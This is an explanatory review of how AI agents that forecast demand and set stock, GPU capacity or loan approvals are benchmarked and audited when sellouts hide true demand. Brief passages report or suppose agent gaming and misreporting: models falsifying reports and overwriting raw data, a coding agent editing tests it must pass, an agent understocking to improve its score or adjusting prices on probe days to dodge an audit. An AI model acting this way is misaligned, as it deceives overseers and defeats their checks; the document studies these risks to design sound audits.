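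Baek and colleagues also report how often each method had stock left over. In the other periods it ran out, and a real shop's records would have hidden any unmet demand. The classical rule ran out in 40% to 53% of periods, depending on the costs, and the model alone in 24% to 26%.

The classical rule would do badly with such records because it treats every figure it receives as demand. In the simplest problem, demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25. The table shows the stock level the rule would settle on, with immediate delivery, if it received only sales figures and kept refitting on the latest records.

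| Newsvendor ratio | Stock, full demand visible | Stock, only sales visible | Periods with all demand met, only sales visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | keeps falling | keeps falling |
| 0.80 | 121 | 108 | 63% |
| 0.95 | 141 | 138 | 94% |

These are the three ratios that InventoryBench uses, and at two of them the rule would produce a clear spiral-down. A language model might detect and correct the problem, or it might make the same mistake. We can't tell which from the published scores, because no agent in the benchmark faced the problem.

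Another difficulty is that Baek and colleagues assume sales equal true demand in the 600 problems that come from real data. Those problems use weekly sales of 200 H&M products in 2019, limited to products that sold in at least 50 of the 52 weeks. That limit excludes long stockouts, but a product that ran short for part of a week would still qualify, and the benchmark would understate demand for that week. An agent that correctly expected more would lose points.

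The highest score is now 0.631, from *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a system built at the retailer JD.com. It uses a language model only in advance, to draw a seasonal sales curve for each product from its description and to help choose an ordering rule. It then places every order using conventional forecasting and inventory mathematics. Without the language model's contributions, the system scored 0.618. A single fixed stock target for each problem, chosen with hindsight, scored 0.589, more than any of the ten methods in the original study.

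The SabreAgent researchers point out that when demand is visible, an agent doesn't need to stock extra to learn about it. Their forecaster also depends on demand being visible, because it combines several forecasting methods and gives more weight to those that assigned a higher probability to the demand that occurred. If the system received only sales, this weighting would favour methods that forecast too low, unless it used something like the censored log score.

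People in a related classroom experiment also saw full demand, so the experiment didn't test them for censorship bias. The 69 participants each played up to three of the real-data problems. They scored 0.534 on average when they saw the model's recommendation and reasons before ordering, and 0.466 when they saw only the classical rule's recommendation. The model scored 0.482 on its own.

### Knowing about a problem and ordering for it

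A low profit doesn't show whether an agent misread demand or read it correctly and ordered badly. Deb and Krishnan (2026) tried to separate these two errors in *STOCKTAKE*. Their agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks while six hidden conditions change: demand, supplier reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and access to the Suez Canal. The agent gets a weekly report of imperfect signals about these conditions and must explain each order in writing. A second language model reads each explanation and lists the conditions the agent named as current problems.

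The skill score measures cost. An agent scores 0 if it spends as much as a simple rule that ignores the signals. It scores 1 if it spends as little as a reference program that calculates the probability of each hidden condition from the same weekly reports. The program's one advantage is that it has the exact probabilities of each condition starting and ending, while the agent has only a description in words.

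| Model | Problems detected | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models detected most problems, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed widely. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested, but counted 104 units stuck behind the congestion as adequate supply and stopped ordering by sea while its shelves were empty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordered too much during a two-week canal closure. It added 80 units to the 117 already in transit, although demand was about 20 a week, and kept paying for them after the canal reopened.

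The detection rates are weaker evidence about forecasting than they seem. They don't penalize false alarms, so an agent that named all six conditions every week would score 100%. They also show only whether the agent called demand a problem, not whether it expected 26 units or 40.

STOCKTAKE's weekly reports show the agent how many sales it missed. A sample report lists demand of 29 units, 27 units served, and a stockout charge of $40. Each missed sale costs $20, so the agent could calculate the two missed sales from the charge alone. Hiding demand in this test would therefore require removing the charge as well as the demand figure.

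The comparison with the reference program also relies on signals that don't depend on what the agent orders. Deb and Krishnan fix the hidden conditions and nearly all the readings before each run starts, so an agent that orders little sees the same demand as one that orders a lot. If the agent's own orders could hide demand, the one that orders little would have worse information. The test includes something similar for one supplier, because the agent has to order from that supplier to learn what share of an order the supplier ships.

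In other experiments too, language models often order badly even when they have a good deal of information about demand. In InventoryBench, Gemini 3 Flash working alone had stock left over in 74% of periods when a missed sale cost the same as holding an unsold unit for a period. When a missed sale cost 19 times as much, that share rose only to 76%, while under the classical rule it rose from 47% to 60%.

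*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested three older models on a version of the newsvendor problem that psychologists had used on people. The models were told that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. They placed 15 orders and saw the actual demand after each one, even when they had sold out. The table shows average orders.

| | High-margin product | Low-margin product |
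|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People, in an earlier experiment | 177 | 134 |

All the models placed orders too close to the average demand of about 150 and did worse than people on the low-margin product. The bias persisted when the researchers supplied the formula for the best order. They describe GPT-4o as nearly optimal, but that is true only when demand follows a skewed distribution, for which the best orders, 165 and 135, are close to 150.

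*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found the same pull towards average demand in most of the five models it tested on a 20-round newsvendor problem. GPT-4o ordered close to average demand, while DeepSeek-V3 moved away from the best order. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no pull. Prompting Qwen 2.5 to reflect more carefully removed more than half of its bias.

The two studies disagree about demand chasing, the habit of moving each order towards the previous period's demand. Liu, Chen and Zhong found that models did this more than people, while Zhao and colleagues found that they did it less. The answer matters more when demand is hidden, because chasing can then lower orders after quiet days but never raise them. An agent that orders 185 units and sees demand of 210 can raise its next order, but if it sees only sales of 185, it has no higher figure to move towards.

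None of these experiments compares visible with hidden demand, so they can't show whether language models order less when they see only sales, as students did in Rudi and Drake's experiment. Repeating that comparison with language models would take little more than replacing the actual demand in each round's feedback with sales and a sellout flag.

AIM-Bench also has a task in which stock carries over between periods and customers wait for goods that have run out. The task records their unfilled orders as negative stock, so the data include the shortage. GPT-4.1 had the lowest average cost in this task and ran out in 25% of periods, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers also compared each order the models placed with the one that would have been best in hindsight.

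### Agents that see only sales

Simulated vending machines come closer to a real shop. In the original test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500, emails suppliers, sets prices and keeps one machine stocked. The simulator calculates how much customers want to buy, caps that figure at the available stock, and reports only the resulting sales to the agent each morning. The agent's score is its net worth at the end.

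Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs in early 2025, compared with $844 for one person who played for five hours. In its best run, it tracked average daily sales and found that weekends were busier. Most of the failures were unrelated to estimating demand. Agents lost track of orders or tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived. One decided to close the business, then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the $2 daily fee.

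*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents a larger version. One agent runs 20 machines from a shared warehouse for 180 days, with 1,372 products to choose from and 40,000 yuan to start. The agent never sees unmet demand. The researchers ran each model three times and compared the results with those of a program that combines the newsvendor rule with weekly restocking.

| Agent | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Stock wasted | Average share of shelf space filled |
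|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 89% |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 42% |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol earned more than the rule-based program, and it did so in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock and made the most gross profit per yuan of stock held, but it came fourth of the five models in net assets. On average, a quarter of its machines were empty each day. Agents that stock too little get better scores on waste rate, as they do on error against sales.

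The evidence suggests that something other than spiral-down left those machines empty, although the result looks similar. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3 often had the missing products in the warehouse but didn't send anyone to restock the machines, which costs 35 yuan per visit. A low demand forecast could make a visit seem not worth the money, but so could poor planning.

The results over time are also ambiguous. In 13 of the 15 runs, net assets grew more slowly late in the test than early on. Agents learning from their own censored sales could produce that pattern, but the weather and holidays also changed, and some agents spent more on storage and visits as time went on. Shi and colleagues therefore don't claim to show whether feedback improved or worsened the agents' decisions.

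An agent in AutoVend has enough information to correct for sellouts, for example with the Tobit method. It can look up the daily sales and remaining stock of every product in every machine, and it can run its own database queries. Net assets don't show whether any agent made such a correction. GPT-6.1 Sol may not have needed one, because an agent that keeps its shelves nearly full sees most of its demand.

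Stock also changes demand in this simulator. A product in a machine that is a quarter full has half the appeal it has in a full one, and a product with fewer than five units on display loses further appeal. An agent that adds stock to find out how much it could sell will also attract more customers, so its test would overstate demand at the usual stock level.

Shi and colleagues based the simulator on six months of sales from 99 real vending machines. When they tested it on a later eight-week period, its total sales came within 0.7% of the real figure. This shows that the simulator reproduces sales well, but not that its unmet demand is realistic, because the real machines never recorded unmet demand.

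Vending-Bench 2 extends the single-machine test to a simulated year, and a competitive version has several agents running one machine each. RetailBench simulates a supermarket for 180 days, and Deb and Krishnan report that only a few models last that long. They also criticise RetailBench for comparing agents with a rule that uses simulator data the agents can't see. An agent could fall short of that rule through bad decisions or lack of information.

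Agents have also run real shops. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, let a Claude model run a small office shop in an experiment called Project Vend. The accounts of such a shop can show whether it made money, but not how much more it could have sold.

### What the scores leave untested

| Test | What the agent sees after a sellout | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|
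| InventoryBench | Full demand | Profit |
| STOCKTAKE | Full demand and a charge for each missed sale | Cost, and whether the agent names hidden problems |
| Large Language Newsvendor | Full demand | Distance from the best order |
| AIM-Bench, task with waiting customers | Unmet orders, as negative stock | Cost, and distance from the best order in hindsight |
| Vending-Bench | Sales | Net worth |
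| AutoVend | Sales and remaining stock | Net assets and several operating measures |

Missed sales lower net worth, so net worth is a fair measure for choosing an agent to run a vending business. But it depends on pricing, purchasing and restocking as well as forecasting. An agent that forecasts demand poorly could still do well by choosing popular products and keeping the machines full. Its forecasts might mislead anyone who used them to decide whether to install more machines.

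The tests that show all the demand give better evidence about particular skills. Models can often recognise a trend, a season or a missing delivery, but they are worse at using that knowledge to place the right order. Researchers have not yet tested whether models would notice that their own records understate demand, or pay for extra stock to find out.

Mukherjee and colleagues study a setting in which the system receives only sales and whether stock sold out. They compare its orders with the single order that would have been best for the complete demand sequence. But they develop a learning method for this one problem and don't test a general-purpose agent that runs a shop. The GPU capacity experiments described earlier also hid demand from a specialised system and scored it against the full record. InvEvolve used a language model to write ordering rules, but had to test them on reconstructed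 demand.

InventoryBench would need few changes to fill this gap. At the end of each period, the agent gets a message listing deliveries, demand, sales and remaining stock. After a sellout, the message could leave out demand. The statistics that come with the classical rule's recommendation would have to use the same shortened record, or they would reveal the missing figures. In one version of the test, the model already outputs the mean and standard deviation it expects for demand, and a scorer could compare these with the demand in the benchmark's files. Running each problem with and without the hidden figures would show how much hiding them worsens forecasts and profits. The 720 synthetic problems would suit this best, because their true demand is known exactly.

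## How could an agent that forecasts and acts be audited?

An auditor can combine the methods from earlier sections into one procedure, starting with the checks that require almost no resources and running probes only if a question remains. Researchers have tested most of the parts separately, but nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure on a deployed agent. Chen and colleagues, who built the GPU system described earlier, leave monitoring and auditability to future work.

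### What to record

The log has to begin before the decision, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a forecast afterwards. The table shows an invented entry for one day at a computing service, where an agent forecasts GPU demand and decides how many GPUs to provide.

| Item | Example | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Full forecast distribution | Bell curve, mean 90, standard deviation 10 | Gives the stated chance of reaching any level |
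| Information behind the forecast | Model version, past use, calendar | Shows whether the limit reflected anything the forecast left out |
| Intended limit | 100 | Shows the agent's own choice, even on a probe day |
| Probability of each possible limit | 90% for 100, 10% for 150 | Supplies the weights for inverse-probability weighting |
| Limit in force | 100 | Shows where the record stops |
| Demand served and sellout flag | 100, capacity reached at 14:20 | Separates exact demand from lower bounds |
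| Requests turned away | 37, including 12 repeats | Gives partial evidence of hidden demand |

The agent should submit its forecast and intended limit before the random draw that determines whether to raise the limit. Software outside the agent's control should write the log, because language models in an experiment described earlier overwrote raw data when they falsified reports.

A forecast of 90 needs to come with a distribution, because the number alone doesn't determine the chance of reaching 100. Refused requests are as hard to count here as for hotels, because automatic retries can make one job look like ten.

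Most of this takes little storage. Chen and colleagues' system already produces a mean, a standard deviation, a capacity and a shortage flag at every step. The probability of each action is harder to provide because the agent has to choose at random some of the time.

### The order of the checks

| Check | What it can show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outcomes censored | How much ordinary accuracy figures leave out | A simple count |
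| Sellout calibration | Whether capacity runs out as often as the agent predicted | Standard statistics, but a proposal for agents that set their own limits |
| Censored score, compared with a simple rival forecast | Which forecast fits better below the limit | Tested on simulated and medical data |
| Sensitivity to hidden selection | Whether the result depends on why limits varied | Tested in simulations |
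| Probes | Demand above the usual limit | Tested in simulations, including one that replayed real traffic |

If an agent almost never runs out of stock, ordinary accuracy measures are good enough and the audit can stop at the first row. The auditor should break down the share of stockouts by product and type of day, because one overall figure can hide a product that is always sold out.

If the agent is calibrated, the expected number of sellouts is the sum of its stated probabilities. The standard error of the count is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p), where p is each stated probability. Both formulas hold even when the forecast and the limit change every day.

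An agent can get a good result at this stage by choosing easy limits, so the auditor should score its forecasts and a rival's at the same limits, and check separately whether the agent's limits made money.

### A worked case

Suppose the agent provides 100 GPUs every day for 200 days, and each day its forecast for demand is a normal distribution with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 10. Capacity is one standard deviation above the mean, so demand should reach it on 15.9% of days, or about 32. But demand reaches capacity on 60 days, or 30%, and the full demand on those days is hidden.

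The standard error of the count is √(200 × 0.159 × 0.841), or 5.2 days, so 60 days is about 5.5 standard errors above the expected count. This calculation treats the days as independent. If busy days cluster so much that 200 days give only as much information as 50 independent ones, the excess is still 2.7 standard errors.

The forecast is wrong, but the count of 60 days at capacity doesn't show whether the predicted mean is too low or the predicted spread too narrow. The table gives the average censored log score (lower is better) that each explanation would get if demand really had a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of 15. The last column assumes the agent keeps its rule of providing one standard deviation more than the mean.

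| Explanation | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected days at capacity | Censored log score | Capacity to provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's forecast | 90 | 10 | 32 | 3.31 | 100 |
| Higher mean only | 94.8 | 10 | 60 | 3.38 | 105 |
| Wider spread only | 90 | 19.1 | 60 | 3.21 | 109 |
| Slightly higher mean, wider spread | 92 | 15 | 59 | 3.17 | 107 |

Raising only the forecast's mean corrects the predicted number of days at capacity but gives a worse score than the agent's original forecast. It makes the quietest days, when demand was below 70, even less likely under the forecast. So if demand follows a bell curve, the ordinary log already suggests that the error is in the spread.

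Hidden selection isn't a concern below 100 here, because capacity was the same every day. If the agent had provided more capacity on days it expected to be busy, the auditor would repeat the analysis with several values of the selection bound to see whether the conclusion changed.

The log doesn't show how far demand rose above 100. If demand averaged 84.6 on the 140 days below capacity and could never exceed 150, average demand over all 200 days could be anywhere from 89 to 104.

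The auditor next raises capacity to 150 on 20 randomly chosen days. Demand on those days has a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of 15. The mean is only 0.6 standard errors above the forecast of 90, so there is no sign that the forecast mean was wrong. For the spread, the test statistic is

(20 − 1) × 15²/10² = 42.8.

If the agent's standard deviation of 10 were right, this statistic would exceed 30.1 only 5% of the time. The agent was therefore wrong about the spread, and it should provide about 107 GPUs instead of 100.

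Twenty probe days still leave the estimates quite uncertain. The 95% interval is 85 to 99 for the mean and 11 to 22 for the standard deviation. Demand would have been above 100 on only about six of those days, so the auditor would have only about six observations from the previously hidden range. The test of the spread also assumes a bell curve, and a few extreme days could produce the same statistic.

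### What changes for an agent that approves loans

For a lending agent, the first check is the share of applicants refused. The log doesn't record whether the refused applicants would have repaid, so the audit has to rely much more on random approvals.

Suppose an agent approves 8,000 of 10,000 loan applicants, and 400 of those approved default. It predicts that 30% of the 2,000 it refuses would default. The bank lends to 100 of the refused applicants, chosen at random, and 15 default. That is 3.3 standard errors below the 30 the agent predicted, so the agent was too pessimistic about the people it refused. Each of the 100 loans represents 20 refused applicants, so the estimated default rate for all 10,000 applicants is (400 + 15 × 20)/10,000, or 7%.

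If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $2,000, the 100 loans lose $4,500. Lending to this group would break even only if no more than 13% defaulted, so the agent was right to refuse the group as a whole, even though its forecast was badly wrong. If the forecast had been correct, the test would have cost $39,000, so this audit costs a lender more when the agent is accurate.

The bank could reduce its losses by making the test loans smaller. But people may find a small loan easier to repay, so the results might not apply to loans of the usual size. The bank also has to wait months or years for the outcomes, while a shop gets the result of a probe the same evening.

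### Testing how the agent uses its records

None of these checks shows whether an agent understands that its sales records are cut off. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that could help. It changes one feature of an agent's stored records, repeats the question and measures how often the answer changes.

Suppose the records show that strategy A scored 0.9 and strategy B scored 0.1. If someone swaps the scores, an agent that relies on results should switch from A to B. It should still choose the same strategy if someone moves A's complete record elsewhere in the file or renames both strategies everywhere.

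Accuracy tests can miss such differences. Xu and colleagues trained five pairs of simple memory systems, and the two systems in each pair made matching choices on the original records. When they reordered the records, one system in each pair never changed its choices, while the other changed 54% to 80% of them.

They also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a choice among four ways of sampling data. Swapping the scores changed about 81% of its choices, after allowing for random variation, while moving complete records changed none. In a longer task, the model ran three new experiments before submitting a final design. Swapping the scores in its initial records lowered its average result from 0.618 to 0.359, even though the new experiments gave it correct information. A random search starting from the same false records scored 0.443.

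An agent with a long history of sales capped by sellouts might have a similar problem. It could keep relying on those figures even after a few probe days add correct ones. An auditor could test this by giving the agent the same sales log with and without sellout flags. If the forecast doesn't change, the agent is probably treating capped sales as demand. This is a proposed use of the method, as Xu and colleagues changed scores, positions and names, not sellout flags.

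The method shows what influences a decision, but it doesn't estimate how well the agent would perform. It can also miss an influence too weak to change the answers to the questions asked, as happened with one of the simple systems tested.

### Randomising single decisions

An auditor may also want to know whether a human or a stronger model should review some of the agent's decisions. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, tested a way to find out. In one benchmark, a customer-service agent proposes an action, such as cancelling an order. Software records the proposal and everything that came before it, then decides at random whether a stronger model reviews the action before the agent takes it.

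Because the probability of each review is known, a form of inverse-probability weighting can estimate the review's effect without knowledge of how the agent works. For GPT-5 nano, a small model, reviewing order cancellations and item changes made success more likely, but the result for payment changes was inconclusive.

Auditors can also use the same data to predict how a fixed review rule would perform. From 2,280 randomised runs, Sawarni and colleagues estimated the benefit of nine rules, such as reviewing every request for order details. They then ran each rule 456 times to check the estimates. The 95% intervals from the two methods overlapped for all nine rules, so the randomised runs were a reasonable substitute for nine separate trials.

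In another experiment, a coding agent was randomly sent a message urging it to edit the tests it had to pass, which the rules prohibited. The message raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points when only one attempt remained. Nobody appears to have adapted this to stocking, but an auditor could do so by randomly reminding the agent of its accuracy score before it orders. If the reminders led to smaller orders, that would be evidence that the agent was understocking to improve its score.

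A probe also changes how a learning agent behaves on later days, because the agent uses what it learned in its next forecasts. Sawarni and colleagues distinguish between an intervention's effect when more interventions may follow and its effect when none do. An auditor who wants to know how the agent will behave after the audit needs the effect with no further interventions, and estimating it requires extra assumptions about how the effect varies between situations. Their experiments used fairly small models, so the results may differ for stronger agents.

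### Judging a replacement

Before replacing an agent, a company can estimate the new one's performance from the old one's logs and some trial runs. The method from Li and colleagues described earlier chooses trials to minimise the sum of d²/q over all pairs of action and situation, where d is how often a pair occurs under the new agent and q is how often it occurs in the data. Li and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most a constant times this sum divided by the number of runs, so better-chosen trials lower the limit on the error.

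Suppose a new agent would provide 120 GPUs on half of all days and 100 on the rest, but the old agent provided 120 on only four of 200 days. The sum is 0.5²/0.02 + 0.5²/0.98, or 12.8. Adding 18 trial days at 120 would lower the sum to 2.8 and cut the limit on the error by about 80%. Another 18 days at 100 would leave that limit almost unchanged.

Once the new system is running, the company can estimate whether it earns more than the old one would have. Laage, Frejinger and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact*, prepared such a test for Air Canada, which planned to try a new demand forecaster on 30 routes. They predicted what those routes would have earned under the old system from the revenue of up to 317 other routes, excluding routes that were nearby or shared many flights with the test routes. The difference between actual and predicted revenue is the estimated effect of the new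 forecaster.

This avoids the problem of hidden demand, because the airline knows its revenue exactly. Laage and colleagues tested the method on 15 six-month periods in which nothing had changed. The best model's prediction of total revenue was off by 1.0% on average, compared with 7% to 10% when the previous year's revenue was used as the prediction.

They then added artificial gains to one of the periods:

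| Gain added | Estimate, neural network | Estimate, linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 3.0% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 5.1% | 4.7% | 5.6% |

They conclude that the method can detect gains of 2% or more. That may not be sensitive enough, since the more cautious estimates quoted earlier put the gain from better unconstraining at 0.5% to 1%. The live trial was inconclusive because the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted air travel while it was running. Like profit, revenue wouldn't show whether the demand forecasts were accurate.

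### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, regulates feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate or minimize the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence the data it later receives, and must take measures to address any such loops.

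That wording describes spiral-down well, but the rule doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. For most systems already on the market by those dates, the rule will apply only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

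The first group includes credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, so it likely covers many lending agents. The rule normally wouldn't cover an agent that orders bread. It probably wouldn't cover one that manages GPUs for efficiency either, unless that agent's failure would endanger health or safety.

The feedback rule also doesn't cover a lending model that never updates after release, although its refusals still hide outcomes. Article 15 requires providers to declare the accuracy of every high-risk system and the metrics they used. But it doesn't explicitly require those metrics to account for missing outcomes, so a lender might report accuracy only for the loans it approved.

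The article doesn't prescribe a log, a score or a probe either. Providers must also have a plan for monitoring high-risk systems after release. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. The checks described here could be part of such a plan.

### Where the procedure could fail

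Probes may cost more than they save. If the GPU agent chose 100 by the newsvendor rule, a missing GPU costs about 5.3 times as much as an idle one. With the daily cost of one idle GPU as the unit, an ordinary day then costs 25.7 units on average and a probe day costs 58. The 20 probes add about 645 units, while raising capacity to 107 saves 2.9 units a day, so recovering the cost of the probes takes more than seven months. Probes at 130 would have added only about 250 units and still shown full demand on over 99% of days, but the auditor couldn't have known that beforehand. There was also evidence of a wider spread in the ordinary log before the probes, so not all of the saving is due to them.

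Extra stock rarely harms customers, but approving a loan at random can leave a borrower with a debt they can't repay, and releasing someone at random can endanger other people. Randomisation is easiest to defend where either decision would be acceptable, such as for applicants just below a lender's threshold. The auditor can learn little from those cases about applicants far below the threshold, and for that group has to rely on differences between human decision-makers or report a range.

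Demand can also change during the audit. In the GPU case, if average demand had climbed steadily from 73 to 111 while the daily spread stayed at 10, the pooled probe days would again have shown a mean of about 92 and a standard deviation of about 15. The auditor would have concluded that the forecast had the wrong spread, when its real fault was ignoring growth. Plotting each probe day's error by date would help distinguish these two faults. If demand is growing, old probe results also become less useful, so the company needs to keep running a few probes.

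If an agent must submit its forecast before the draw, it can't forecast carefully only on probe days, but it might still recognise a probe afterwards and react to it. If it also controls prices, it could raise them on probe days to keep demand close to its forecast, so the auditor should fix prices and promotions before the draw too. The experiments by Sawarni and colleagues measure the total effect of an intervention, which includes any reaction to being reviewed. An agent reviewed half the time may also behave differently from one that is rarely reviewed.

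An auditor can partly check for such reactions using the log. Because probe days are drawn at random, demand should fall below 100 about as often on them as on ordinary days, which in the GPU case means about 14 of the 20 probe days. A clear difference would suggest that the agent or its users had responded to the extra capacity, but with only 20 days, the count would have to differ from 14 by more than four to stand out from chance.
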